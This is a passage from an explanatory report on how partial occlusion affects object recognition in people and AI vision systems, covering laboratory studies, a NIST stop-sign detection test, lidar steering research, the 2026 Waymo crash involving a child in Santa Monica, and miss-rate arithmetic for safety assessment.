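| ResNeXt-50 with Deep Feature Augmentation | designed for occlusion | 73.4% | 66.8% | 57.6% |
| CompositionalNet | designed for occlusion | 67.9% | 54.3% | 44.0% |

These models date from 2014 to 2021, so their scores are now of historical interest, but the human scores should stay relevant longer. People made nearly four times as many errors on heavily occluded objects as on visible ones, 20.0% against 5.3%. Their accuracy fell by 14.7 percentage points and Swin's by 16.8, so most of Swin's loss probably came from missing information that people could not make up for either. At the heaviest level of occlusion, Swin's accuracy was 2.8 points lower than people's, a difference of about five images out of 184.

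The weaker models trailed people even when nothing was hidden. VGG-16 was 19 points behind on visible objects and 25 points behind on heavily occluded ones, so heavy occlusion added only six points to its deficit. Kassaw and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on visible objects predicted its rank on occluded ones. ViT-B's scores barely changed with occlusion, but this result is doubtful because it scored 80.0% on visible objects in the full test set, and no other model's score on visible objects differed by more than five points between the two sets.

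For both people and Swin, errors rose more between the first two levels than between the last two. If the occluded objects were on average 25% and 75% hidden, errors grew faster at first, though levels this broad could mask a steeper rise.

The comparison may also overstate how well the models do relative to people. The researchers set the blur and size limits so that the best models would score about 90% on visible objects. On the full test set, which includes small and blurred images, the same version of Swin scored only 59.7% on heavily occluded objects. People were not tested on the full set, and they may recognize objects better than models do when the objects are small, blurred and occluded at once.

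### Vehicles that are mostly hidden

Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2019) found a much wider gap in an earlier experiment, reported in *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models*. They pasted two to four cut-out objects, such as animals and furniture, over each vehicle in 500 photographs of aeroplanes, bicycles, buses, cars and motorbikes. In 77% of the images, the cut-outs hid 60% to 80% of the vehicle.

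The researchers recruited 25 people online, gave them unlimited time and asked them to type the name of the object inside a red box. Participants did not know the five categories in advance. The models had trained on unoccluded vehicles and had to choose one of the five.

| Viewer or model | Vehicle fully visible | Vehicle behind cut-outs |
|---|---|---|
| People | not tested | 93.3% |
| Two-stage voting | 92.9% | 67.0% |
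| VGG16 | 94.7% | 62.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.1% | 54.0% |
| AlexNet | 89.8% | 50.0% |

The human score excludes 5,359 answers that fitted none of the five categories or more than one, as well as 300 answers about oversized images. If the 5,359 all counted as errors, human accuracy would be about 73%, which is still higher than every model's but only 6 points above the best one instead of 26. True human accuracy is probably between 73% and the reported score, because some of the excluded answers may have been correct but vague.

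The researchers' two-stage model first detects parts such as wheels and number plates, then checks whether their arrangement fits a vehicle. Removing the information about arrangement lowered accuracy from 67.0% to 58.9% for vehicles behind cut-outs, but by only 3 points for visible vehicles. A few visible parts are therefore more useful to a model that also has information about their arrangement.

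### Comparisons with newer models

Newer comparisons test skills related to recognizing an object behind a real occluder, but not that task itself. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) tested 50 people and 1,038 models on images of everyday objects whose outlines had been broken into fragments. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose from 12 categories. With 35% of the fragments left, they were right half the time, whereas most models did little better than guessing. GPT-4o, which had much more training data than most of the others, came close to human accuracy.

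Recent models can still score far below people. On 60 questions in *GestaltBench* (2026) that require combining local cues into a whole, two people averaged 66.7%, while Qwen3.7-Plus scored 30.0%, GLM-5V-Turbo 28.3% and GPT-5.5 18.3%. But in one of the benchmark's task families, the best model scored 88%, compared with a human average of 71%.

Two other tests measured how well people and models infer what is hidden. In *CAPTURe* (2025), people and models counted objects arranged in a pattern that an occluder partly covered. People's counts in real photographs were off by 3.8% and those of GPT-4o, the best model, by 14.8%. In *Beyond the Visible* (2025), Liu, Gao and colleagues asked 22 models and three volunteers questions such as how many tyres a partly hidden truck has. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did much worse than the volunteers, and models inferred an object's full appearance less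 reliably as more of it was hidden. But the researchers had removed images in which the target was unrecognisable, so the test provides little evidence about when recognition fails.

A model can therefore match people at one of these tasks and fail badly at another. None of the four results measures the gap between people and models in recognizing pedestrians behind parked cars.

### How people complete a partly visible object

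People seem to need extra processing time to recognise an object from fragments. Tang, Buia and colleagues (2014), in *A role for recurrent processing in object completion*, studied 18 epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted in their brains to locate seizures. The patients saw grey images of animals, chairs, faces, fruits and vehicles for 150 milliseconds. Some objects were whole, and others showed only through randomly placed, soft-edged holes that left 9% to 25% of the object visible. The researchers adjusted the number of holes so that each patient named about 80% of these partial objects correctly.

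Signals from some electrodes differed between categories even when so little was visible, but the difference appeared later. It took about 155 milliseconds to emerge for whole objects and roughly 120 to 160 milliseconds longer for partial ones, depending on the method of analysis. Weaker contrast in the partial images could explain some of the delay, but 73 to 93 milliseconds remained when the researchers equalised contrast for six of the patients. The delay was longest in the higher visual areas, which respond to whole objects more than to simple edges.

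Tang and colleagues attributed the delay to recurrent processing. In a single forward pass, each layer of a network processes the image once and sends its result to the next. Recurrent connections send results back to the same layer or to earlier ones, so the network can revise its first interpretation. To test this in people, the researchers showed ten volunteers the images for 33 to 150 milliseconds, then replaced some of them with a noise pattern, which is thought to interrupt this revision. After short exposures, the noise made partial objects harder to recognise but had little effect on whole ones.

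They also tested a model that used a single forward pass. Its accuracy fell at levels of occlusion that did not impair people's recognition, and adding a recurrent network on top improved it. This kind of network stores a pattern of activity for each whole object. A partly hidden object produces an incomplete version of that pattern, and the units repeatedly adjust to one another until they settle on a stored pattern. For example, if a wheel and a window activate part of the pattern for a car, the connections between units can restore the rest.

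Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, repeated the test with 325 objects. Viewers chose the correct category out of five 80% of the time with 35% of the object visible, and 59% of the time with 10% visible. Human errors therefore also grew faster as more was hidden. For each additional 10% of the object hidden, the error rate rose on average by at most about 3 percentage points up to 65% hidden, and by about 8 points between 65% and 90%.

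### Uniform masks and real occluders

The images in both experiments had missing parts but no textured object in front. Zhu and colleagues added a recurrent network of the 2017 design to AlexNet to test whether the same remedy works with real occluders.

| Images | AlexNet features alone | With the recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles behind cut-outs | 48.6% | 46.0% |
| Objects behind a uniform mask | 40.9% | 46.8% |
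| Fully visible vehicles | 85.4% | 77.7% |

The recurrent network helped only with uniform masks. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a real occluder adds misleading features, which make it harder for the network to recover the right pattern, whereas a uniform mask mainly suppresses features. Misleading features cannot be the whole explanation, because the network also lowered accuracy on fully visible vehicles. The network can store only a limited number of patterns, and the vehicle photographs may have been too varied for it.

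Kassaw and colleagues provide further evidence that an occluder's texture affects recognition. They covered visible objects with boxes of random size and position. When more than half the object was hidden, one version of DeiT was right 74.8% of the time with black boxes but only 35.9% with zebra-print boxes. Swin's accuracy hardly changed, at 78.5% with black boxes and 76.2% with zebra print. A test with black boxes alone would have made the two models look similar.

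Artificial occluders can still be useful for ranking models. Kassaw and colleagues found that their 14 models ranked in broadly the same order with real occluders as with five artificial kinds, but the error rates differed. The best version of Swin scored between 73% and 79% on objects more than half hidden by artificial occluders, compared with 59.7% behind real ones. Some of that difference may come from the photographs, since the researchers added the artificial occluders to images of objects in plain view.

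### Whether machines need recurrent connections

Later brain recordings support the idea that occlusion requires extra processing. In *Beyond core object recognition*, Rajaei, Mohsenzadeh and colleagues (2019) recorded magnetic fields from the brains of 15 people. Objects could first be told apart from these signals after 79 milliseconds when fully visible, and after 123 milliseconds when 60% hidden. Showing a noise pattern after the image impaired recognition only when the objects were occluded. A recurrent model matched human accuracy on these images, while AlexNet fell short. In *Recurrent processing improves occluded object recognition and gives rise to perceptual hysteresis*, Ernst, Burwick and Triesch (2021) also found that recurrence helped artificial networks recognize occluded objects.

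Researchers disagree about whether a machine needs loops or just more processing steps. Tang and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that a recurrent network with a fixed number of steps can be rewritten as a deeper one without loops. Kang, Midler and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away*, trained 23 network designs on pictures of clothing and bags, with one item hiding 50% to 75% of another. A network with twelve convolutional layers and no loops did nearly as well as the best recurrent one. Accuracy depended mainly on the number of successive processing steps, up to about eight. Older comparisons may therefore have favoured recurrence because their single-pass models were too shallow. Swin, which came close to human accuracy in the 2024 study, also works in a single pass.

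Kang and colleagues found that most of their recurrent networks identified the hidden item better if they first had to identify the item in front. Knowing the occluder helps to account for the missing and unfamiliar features, an effect called explaining away. Single-pass networks also did better when they identified the occluder at an earlier layer than the hidden item, so the benefit does not require recurrence.

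People showed a similar effect, identifying the hidden object 76.5% of the time when they had seen the occluder on its own beforehand, compared with 72.5% after seeing an unrelated object. The researchers kept only 41 of 182 participants after checks on attention and response time, so the exact figures may not hold for people in general. But the result fits the 2017 experiment, in which viewers did better when a black shape visibly covered the missing parts than when the parts were absent, so an occluder that misleads a classifier can help a person.

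### From laboratory images to the road

Viewing time affects the gap between people and machines. Participants in the 2024 study averaged about 18 seconds per image, and those in the 2019 study had no time limit. The epilepsy patients had 150 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h covers 250 metres in 18 seconds and about 2 metres in 150 milliseconds. A driver's glance is much closer to 150 milliseconds than to 18 seconds. People also lose some of their advantage when something interrupts their processing of a partly visible object.

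Familiarity with the classes could also affect the comparison, because the models in the 2019 and 2024 studies had trained on the same categories used in the test. Kassaw and colleagues checked this by merging fine classes, such as counting parrots and poultry as birds. The gap between Swin and people hardly changed. In the 2017 experiment, viewers also did well with unfamiliar shapes. Their lead over the recurrent model was especially large for faces, so an average over many classes may understate how well people recognise a pedestrian whose head is visible.

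The answer format changes what an accuracy score means. Random guessing is right 20% of the time with five categories but about 4% with 23. Typed answers remove most of the benefit of guessing, but researchers then have to decide which words count as correct. In the 2019 study, that decision could change human accuracy by as much as 20 percentage points.

People in these experiments also knew where to look, because a red box or a cross marked the target or the object appeared at the centre of the screen. A driver has to notice pedestrians who may be unexpected or at the edge of their view, and usually there is no pedestrian to see. Every image contained a target, so the experiments could not measure how often people would report a pedestrian who wasn't there.

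On the other hand, still images don't show motion. Pflugfelder and colleagues note that psychologists believe the brain combines glimpses of a moving object over time. A driver may also see more of a pedestrian from one moment to the next. Laboratory accuracy could therefore be higher or lower than a driver's. Comparisons with a human driver, such as the one made after a self-driving car's crash in Santa Monica, also depend on when the driver looks, how soon they react and how hard they brake.

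## Tests and a crash involving moving vehicles

A driving system takes repeated images as it approaches a half-hidden pedestrian, so it can miss them in the first image and still recognise them in a later one. Each image is taken a fraction of a second after the last and from slightly nearer, so the pedestrian looks larger and the occluder hides a different share of them. A detector that misses the pedestrian in ten images and finds them in the eleventh has a very high miss rate, but no harm follows if the vehicle still has room to brake. A detector that misses the pedestrian in only two images can be more dangerous if those misses delay braking until it is too late.

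To stop safely, a moving vehicle must start recognising a target, and keep recognising it, from farther away than its stopping distance. An error curve alone does not show where this steady recognition begins, because the hidden share of the target keeps changing as the vehicle approaches.

### The distance a car needs to stop

In January 2026, Vassilev and colleagues at the US standards institute NIST published a test built on this comparison. They add two distances together:

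reaction distance = s × r / 3.6

braking distance = s² / (250 × f)

Here s is the speed in kilometres per hour, r is the reaction time in seconds, and f is the friction coefficient, which measures how well the tyres grip the road. The study uses an f of 0.75 for dry asphalt and 0.25 for wet. Dividing by 3.6 converts the speed to metres per second. The 250 is a rounded constant that combines the same conversion with the strength of gravity.

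At 30 mph, or 48.3 km/h, a car with a reaction time of one second travels 13.4 m before it starts to brake. On dry asphalt it then needs 48.3² / (250 × 0.75) = 12.4 m to stop, for a total of about 25.8 m. The same formula gives these distances at other speeds:

| Speed | Reaction distance | Braking distance, dry | Total, dry | Total, wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 4.5 m | 1.4 m | 5.9 m | 8.6 m |
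| 17 mph | 7.6 m | 4.0 m | 11.6 m | 19.6 m |
| 25 mph | 11.2 m | 8.6 m | 19.8 m | 37.1 m |
| 30 mph | 13.4 m | 12.4 m | 25.8 m | 50.7 m |

Reaction distance grows in proportion to speed, and braking distance grows with the square of speed. Late recognition lengthens the reaction distance. If a system takes half a second longer to recognise a target at 30 mph, the car travels another 6.7 m before it starts braking.

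A friction value of 0.75 means slowing at about 7.2 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop, although Vassilev and colleagues call the result a comfortable stop. A gentle stop from 30 mph, at 3 m/s², would take about 43 m. A system that only just passes their test would therefore brake very hard at every partly hidden sign.

### A stop sign behind a parked ambulance

The NIST study used a stop sign as the target. In CARLA, a driving simulator, a car drove towards the sign at a steady 30 mph while five detectors processed the view from its front camera. The detectors were YOLOv8, YOLOv9 and three transformer models (DETR50, DETR101 and RT-DETR). All five were trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, with no extra training on driving scenes or simulator images.

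At each distance, the researchers averaged the five confidence scores for "stop sign", counting any score below 0.20 as zero. The system passed if the average reached 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 m of the sign (slightly less than the formula's figure) and stayed at or above 0.75 afterwards.

This threshold is high. If one of the five detectors finds nothing, the other four need an average score of 0.94. A real vehicle might well act on weaker evidence, so a failure in this test does not always mean that the sign went undetected.

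The first set of experiments had 972 scenarios. Cloud, rain, fog, the sun's height and the sun's direction each took three values, giving 243 combinations of weather and light. The researchers tested each combination with four levels of occlusion of the sign (none, low, moderate and high). In good weather with the sign unobstructed, the average confidence passed 0.75 well before the stopping distance and kept rising as the car approached.

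In the moderate condition, a parked ambulance hid part of the sign. The weather was clear and the sun was well above the horizon. When the car was 25.55 m away, the average confidence was still close to zero, and it passed 0.75 only once the car was less than 13.55 m away.

By then the car could not stop in time. With a reaction time of one second, it would cover 13.4 of the remaining 13.55 m before braking and reach the sign at almost 30 mph. With a reaction time of half a second, it would still reach the sign at about 20 mph. Under the same formula, a car with a one-second reaction time can stop within 13.55 m only if it is travelling at about 19 mph or less.

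This run would have failed even with a lower confidence threshold, because an average near zero at 25.55 m means that practically none of the detectors gave the sign a score of 0.20 or more. But in one of 1,056 further scenarios with harsher weather and other occluders, a tree partly covered the sign in heavy rain and fog, and the average was 0.70 at the stopping distance. A threshold of 0.7 would have turned that failure into a pass, though only briefly, because confidence then fluctuated until the car was about 8 m away.

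### How much of the delay came from the ambulance

Vassilev and colleagues describe four runs with the ambulance in its moderate position.

| Conditions | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it reached 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, daylight | near zero | 13.55 m |
| Rain, night | near zero | about 12.55 m |
| Rain and some cloud, daylight | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Cloud, rain and fog, night | near zero | 11–12 m |

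The ambulance alone shortened the recognition distance by at least 12 m, because without it the confidence passed 0.75 before the stopping distance. Rain, fog and darkness shortened it by at most another 2.5 m. The researchers picked these runs as examples of failure, so these distances are not averages. Of the weather conditions in the full set, fog and a low sun impaired recognition the most.

Geometry may explain why the distances are so similar. In an invented example, the sign is 0.75 m wide and its centre is 4 m to the right of the camera's path. The ambulance is parked 5 m in front of the sign, with its nearest edge 2.5 m to the right of the path. The sign starts to appear when the car is 16 m from it and is fully visible at 12 m. At 30 mph, the sign goes from hidden to fully visible in about a third of a second. Any competent detector would therefore detect the sign at roughly the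 same distance in any weather, and a better one would detect it only a few metres sooner.

The study cannot confirm this, because the paper does not report what share of the sign the ambulance hid at each distance. If half the sign was visible at 25 m, all five detectors failed at recognition, but if only a sliver was visible, there was little to recognise. These possibilities call for different remedies, and recording the hidden share in every frame would show which one occurred.

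In the run with rain at night, the average rose to 0.68 at 16.55 m, fell to 0.55 at 13.55 m, and passed 0.75 a metre later. Vassilev and colleagues are right to worry about such reversals, since a sudden loss of confidence could make a vehicle stop braking. However, they scored each image on its own, whereas driving systems usually track objects from one image to the next. Tracking should compensate for a short lapse but would not help with a sign that no detector has found yet.

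### Low and high occlusion

Denser fog lowered confidence at every level of occlusion, and an obstruction delayed the detector's classification of the sign. For low and high occlusion, the paper plots the confidence of YOLOv8 alone against distance, with a separate line for each level of fog, but states no values. Readers therefore can't calculate from the text how much longer the delay was under high occlusion than under low.

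The levels would not form a consistent scale even with the numbers. The low and moderate conditions used an ambulance in two positions, while the high condition used a fire truck. The paper's list of test objects places the truck behind the sign, where it acts as camouflage. A truck behind the sign hides none of it, though a large red background may well make a red sign harder to pick out, but the paper's captions describe the sign as significantly obscured.

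Occluder type and placement varied together, and no test varied physical size alone. The comparison between the two ambulance positions comes closest to a controlled test, but it tests placement. Measuring the effect of size would require enlarging a single occluder in steps, keeping its position fixed, and reporting the recognition distance at each step.

Confidence was also unstable when nothing blocked the view. When the researchers changed the contrast, texture and colour of an unobstructed sign in clear simulated weather, average confidence was about 0.40 at the stopping distance. Erratic confidence during a run is therefore not enough to conclude that the sign was occluded.

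### Road tests at 10 and 25 mph

The team also drove a real car towards a stop sign that was partly blocked by a person standing in front of it. A human driver stayed in control, and the same five detectors processed the camera images.

In the 10 mph test, average confidence rose above 0.75 about 28 m from the sign and stayed high until 12 m. At about 10 m it fell from 0.85 to 0.15, then recovered and rose above 0.75 again at 7 m, just before the stopping distance of 6 m. The driver had slowed to about 5 mph during the approach. The system passed if judged only by its confidence at 6 m, but it failed the requirement that confidence should not drop after reaching the threshold.

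At 25 mph, average confidence stayed close to zero from 39 m to the stopping distance of 19 m, and passed 0.75 only about 13 m from the sign. Vassilev and colleagues use disagreement between detectors as a warning that the result is unreliable. This method can give no warning when every detector misses the sign, as all five did in the early part of this approach.

The higher speed could have caused the later recognition, since camera images blur more at speed, an effect the paper mentions the simulator leaves out. The person's position could also explain it, because the researchers describe only one run at each speed and the person may have covered a different part of the sign in each. A small sideways shift alone could account for the difference at 25 m from the sign, where confidence was above 0.75 in the slow test and near zero in the fast one. The drop at 10 m in the slow test could have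 a similar cause, because the person's position in front of the sign shifts as the camera moves.

The road tests show that late recognition and sudden lapses happen outside the simulator, which has simplified weather and images that are not photorealistic. There are too few tests to measure how common either problem is. A current driving system would also have trained on road scenes, and it may have a map that already marks the stop sign, though a map would not show a pedestrian.

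### Whether lidar and radar help with a blocked view

The NIST test car carried lidar and radar as well as a camera, but the researchers used only the camera images. Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections, and radar does the same with radio waves. Both can work in the dark, which was one of the difficulties in the simulated runs.

Neither lidar nor radar can detect a person through a parked van. The van reflects laser pulses before they reach a person behind it. Radio waves can sometimes pass under or around a vehicle, but a child reflects them weakly. Mounting a sensor on the roof may help only a little. In the earlier example of a pedestrian standing behind a car bonnet, raising the sensor from 1.4 m to 2 m above the road reveals only another 6 cm of their body.

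Lidar can still help just after a person comes into view, because it measures distance directly rather than inferring it from the apparent height of a half-visible body. In *CARE*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how quickly it helps when the lidar saves resources by aiming most of its pulses at objects the system is already tracking. The system is not yet tracking a person who has just stepped out from behind a van, so the lidar sends few pulses in their direction.

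The researchers simulated this on 150 recorded scenes from nuScenes, the driving dataset that Kumar and colleagues also used. They counted 4,148 first sightings, the first labelled moments when new objects appeared within 50 m. Even with every pulse available, the lidar detector found only 24.5% of these objects at first sighting, compared with 49.4% across all the moments when objects were in range. New objects are harder to detect, but not only because of occlusion, since many first sightings are probably distant vehicles that have just come into range.

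The CARE method uses the camera to steer the lidar. It reserves 30% of the pulses for directions where the camera detects something that doesn't match any existing track. With 35% of the usual number of pulses, CARE recovered 88% of the first sightings that a full scan would find, compared with 70% when the lidar relied on existing tracks alone. On average, it detected a new object about 60 milliseconds sooner, the time a vehicle takes to travel 0.8 m at 30 mph.

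They then simulated a pedestrian darting out from behind a parked vehicle, with the lidar limited to 10% of its pulses.

| Where the lidar aimed its pulses | Distance at detection | Runs in which the car braked | Closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At tracked objects, and where the camera saw something | about 15 m | all | at least 5.7 m |
| At tracked objects only | 11.9 m | 3 of 5 | 4.0 m |

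No run ended in a collision. The three extra metres of detection distance came from restoring pulses that the reduced scan had left out. Aiming the pulses better cannot increase the detection distance beyond that of a full scan. In a more crowded version of the scene, CARE and a full scan both detected the pedestrian at 15.1 m.

The simulated camera was also better than a real one because Gong and colleagues gave it the pedestrian's true position as soon as the pedestrian was visible. Their method still kept its lead when they made the camera miss up to 40% of objects. In recordings from a real car, CARE detected new objects earlier than the track-based scan in 17 of 104 cases, later in 8, and at the same time in the rest. The lidar and camera together therefore look useful for shortening the delay after a target appears, but there is still little evidence of a large effect on the road.

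### Covered sensors are a different problem

Besides adding the lens dirt described earlier, Kumar and colleagues degraded the lidar and radar recordings in nuScenes, again without placing anything in front of the target. They switched off one of the five radars at random, deleted a chosen percentage of the returns, or removed every lidar point in a wedge in front of the car.

They then ran three systems on the degraded data. The score of a system that outlines vehicles fell by 28%, from 47.4 to 34.3. The score of one that draws a map of the road fell by 15%, from 70.9 to 60.1, and that of an object detector that combines camera and lidar fell by 14%, from 56.6 to 48.6. The tasks and scoring rules differ, so the smaller losses do not show that combining sensors protects against damage.

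When mud covers one sensor's lens, a second sensor is likely to help because the mud does not block its view. But a van that hides a child stands between the child and every sensor on the car, so the sensors all fail together.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that deleting a region of lidar points imitates a large vehicle blocking the view. The resemblance is loose because a real vehicle returns many points itself. The system can use those points to infer that there is a space behind the vehicle that no sensor can see, whereas a deleted region leaves it without that clue.

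### The Santa Monica crash

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo robotaxi struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Two federal agencies opened investigations. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for the causes of accidents and recommends changes, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and can seek recalls.

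The most detailed public account of the crash is the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report based on video from the car and from a school surveillance camera. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school on Pearl Street. It then turned left onto 24th Street with no one inside and headed north at 17 mph. The morning was clear and the road was dry.

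In the opposite lane, five vehicles were queuing for the stop sign at Pearl Street. The girl got out of the fifth through its right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo car. She went to the front of her vehicle and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The Waymo car was approaching from the head of the queue, so the Suburban stood between it and the girl. The Waymo car braked and hit her near its front-right headlight, so she had made it most of the way across its path. She fell, then walked to the kerb. The car stopped almost immediately.

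Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, then slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. The federal account confirms the initial speed and the braking, but gives neither the speed at impact nor the time of detection.

NHTSA opened its case five days after the crash with a two-page notice, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The three descriptions differ slightly.

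| Detail | NTSB | NHTSA | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the girl came from | between her own vehicle and a Suburban, both in a queue | behind a double-parked SUV | behind a tall, stopped SUV |
| Speed before braking | 17 mph | not given | about 17 mph |
| Speed at impact | not given | not given | under 6 mph |
| When the car detected her | not given | not given | as she began to emerge |
| After the impact | fell, then walked to the kerb; minor injuries | minor injuries, as reported by Waymo | stood up immediately and walked to the sidewalk |

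The NTSB's description of a queue is probably the more reliable one, because the agency had examined video by the time it published. The difference matters a little for blame, because a double-parked car suggests that someone is about to get out, while a queue at a stop sign is ordinary traffic. Either way, the car had other warnings, since NHTSA also mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Police told the Santa Monica Daily Press that the girl had crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the guard (*Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*).

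Both investigations appear to be still open as of early December 2026. The NTSB's findings are marked as preliminary, and Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reported in March that the agency's investigation was ongoing. NHTSA does not seem to have announced a result. In November it opened a new recall query covering 2,895 vehicles, but Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) explains that the query concerns school buses, not this crash.

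### Late visibility and failed recognition

If Waymo's account is right, the crash provides little evidence of how well its detector handles a partly hidden child. A Suburban is about 1.9 m high and would hide a nine-year-old completely, so the Waymo car's cameras and lidar could not have detected her until she reached the Suburban's rear corner.

She must have been partly hidden for only a very short time. If she was moving at 3 metres per second and her body was 0.3 m across from the car's point of view, she would have gone from fully hidden to fully visible in a tenth of a second, while the car moved about 0.76 m. If a detector needed to see half of her rather than the first sliver, the car would have travelled only about 0.38 m further before detecting her.

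At such close range, even that much can affect the impact. A car braking at the rate in the NIST formula needs about half a metre to stop from 6 mph. If the Waymo car had started braking 0.38 m sooner, it would have hit her at about 3 mph. Still, perfect recognition would have gained only a fraction of a metre, compared with a shortfall of 12 m in the ambulance test, where recognition may have failed.

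This reading depends on one statement by the company involved. If part of the girl was visible earlier in the car's recordings, perhaps through the Suburban's windows or in the gap between the vehicles, the crash would also be a case of late recognition. The investigators have the video needed to check this. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, asked Waymo to publish the video, partly to show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

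### Waymo's comparison with a human driver

Waymo also said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so a collision at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph. If Waymo's estimate is right, the car's quick response probably spared her a much worse injury.

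The model is called NIEON, for a non-impaired driver with eyes always on the conflict. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) describes it as a consistently attentive driver who "simply does not exist in the human population". Waymo built it so that drunk, drowsy or distracted drivers would not make its cars look good by comparison.

The claimed 14 mph impact would mean that the human began braking about 0.3 seconds later than the car, if both braked at the rate in the NIST formula and reached the girl at the same place. That is a plausible gap between a person and a computer, but outsiders cannot check the claim because, as The Robot Report pointed out, the company has not released a video.

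Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, has a more basic objection. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argues that the model begins when the child becomes visible and leaves out what a careful driver would have done before that. Children step out from between cars every morning at school drop-off, so a careful and competent driver would expect it and slow down. The comparison should therefore not start both drivers at the same speed.

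Simple arithmetic supports him. Under constant braking, a car that slows from 17 mph to 6 mph by the time it reaches the girl covers the distance it would need to stop completely from √(17² − 6²), or about 16 mph. This holds however hard the car brakes. According to the NTSB, the crash happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 12 m beyond the end of a zone with a 15 mph limit. If the car had still been going 15 mph when it began braking at the same point, it would have stopped just short of her.

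The slower-reacting human driver could also have avoided contact by slowing to 13 or 14 mph beforehand, assuming a delay of 0.7 to 1 second before braking. That reduction of 3 or 4 mph would have more than made up for the slower reaction. These figures are based on a fixed position for the girl, but a slower car would also have reached her later, when she might already have been out of its path.

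In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, pointed out that Waymo cars keep to the speed limit in school zones and many human drivers do not. He said the collision would have been much more severe at a higher speed. Koopman compares the car with a careful driver, Riggs compares it with the drivers actually on the road, and Waymo compares it with an attentive driver who arrives at the same speed.

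NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for a street near a school at drop-off time and whether it kept to the posted limits. Waymo's model does not cover either question. The car's speed through the 15 mph zone and measured speeds of human drivers passing the same queue would help answer both.

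## What this means for safety assessment

To estimate from an error curve how many pedestrians a vehicle will miss on real streets, an assessor also needs to know how common each level of occlusion is there. The assessor multiplies the share of pedestrians at each level by the miss rate at that level, then adds the results.

For example, the KITTI miss rates are 3% for fully visible pedestrians and 27% for largely occluded ones. On a street where 90% of pedestrians are fully visible and 10% are largely occluded, the overall miss rate is 0.90 × 3% + 0.10 × 27% = 5.4%. With a 70/30 mix, it is 10.2%. These mixes are hypothetical, but the same detector could miss nearly twice as large a share of pedestrians in one district as in another. Largely occluded pedestrians account for half of the misses on the first street and about four-fifths on the second.

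The detection counts that Onyenweaku and colleagues published imply that about 60% of pedestrians in the KITTI test images are visible, 23% are partly hidden and 17% are largely hidden. With a miss rate of 10% for partly hidden pedestrians, the overall miss rate is about 9%, and largely hidden pedestrians account for just over half of the misses.

The shares also depend on what the assessor counts. If one person stands behind a hedge for 20 seconds and another crosses in plain view in 4 seconds, counting video frames gives the first person five times the weight of the second. For safety, it makes more sense to count each encounter once, using the occlusion level when the vehicle has to start braking.

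### Why average occlusion misleads

The miss rate at the average occlusion fraction can replace the sum only if the error curve is a straight line. In the six-part model, a street with equal numbers of pedestrians at 10% and 70% hidden has a miss rate of (0.1% + 74.4%) / 2, or about 37%. Using the average of 40% hidden gives 18%, which understates the street's miss rate by about half.

Using the average amount hidden can also overstate misses. If half the pedestrians are 50% hidden and half are 90% hidden, the model misses 66% of them, but the curve gives 74% at the average of 70%. By Jensen's inequality, the average understates misses where the curve is getting steeper and overstates them where it is levelling off. Most street scenes contain many visible people and a few heavily hidden ones, so understatement is probably the more common mistake.

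### Repeated misses

If a detector misses a largely hidden pedestrian in 27% of images and each miss is independent of the others, the chance of five misses in a row is 0.27⁵, or 0.14%. At ten images a second, five misses would delay the vehicle's reaction by half a second.

But a parked van hides the same legs in all five images, so the misses tend to come together. Suppose a detector misses a quarter of these pedestrians in every image and the rest in only 2.7% of images. The overall miss rate is still 27%, but the chance of five misses in a row is 25%, about 175 times higher than if the misses were independent. A benchmark that scores each image separately gives a 27% miss rate in both cases.

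Long runs of misses occur in real recordings. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann et al., 2026) analysed BEVFusion, a system that combines lidar and camera data. BEVFusion found 60% of the cars in nuScenes, but in one scene it missed a car in the vehicle's own lane for 38 labelled frames in a row, about 19 seconds. If each frame had an independent 40% chance of a miss, a run that long would have a probability of less than one in a quadrillion. The scoring may have contributed, because a detection more than 2 metres from the object's labelled centre counts as a miss.

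Even a long run of misses may not cause a crash. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models what happens when a self-driving car has to brake, for example because the car ahead slows down. The system may detect the hazard in time, detect it late or overlook it. An overlooked hazard can pass without a crash if the car ahead speeds up again, and a crash can follow a timely detection if another car cuts in too closely.

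The time available to notice a hazard also depends on the situation. In the model, an overlooked hazard on a fast stretch between intersections lasts an average of 0.8 seconds before the system notices it or it causes an accident, compared with 2.9 seconds at low speed in an intersection. Half a second of consecutive misses is therefore much more dangerous on the fast stretch.

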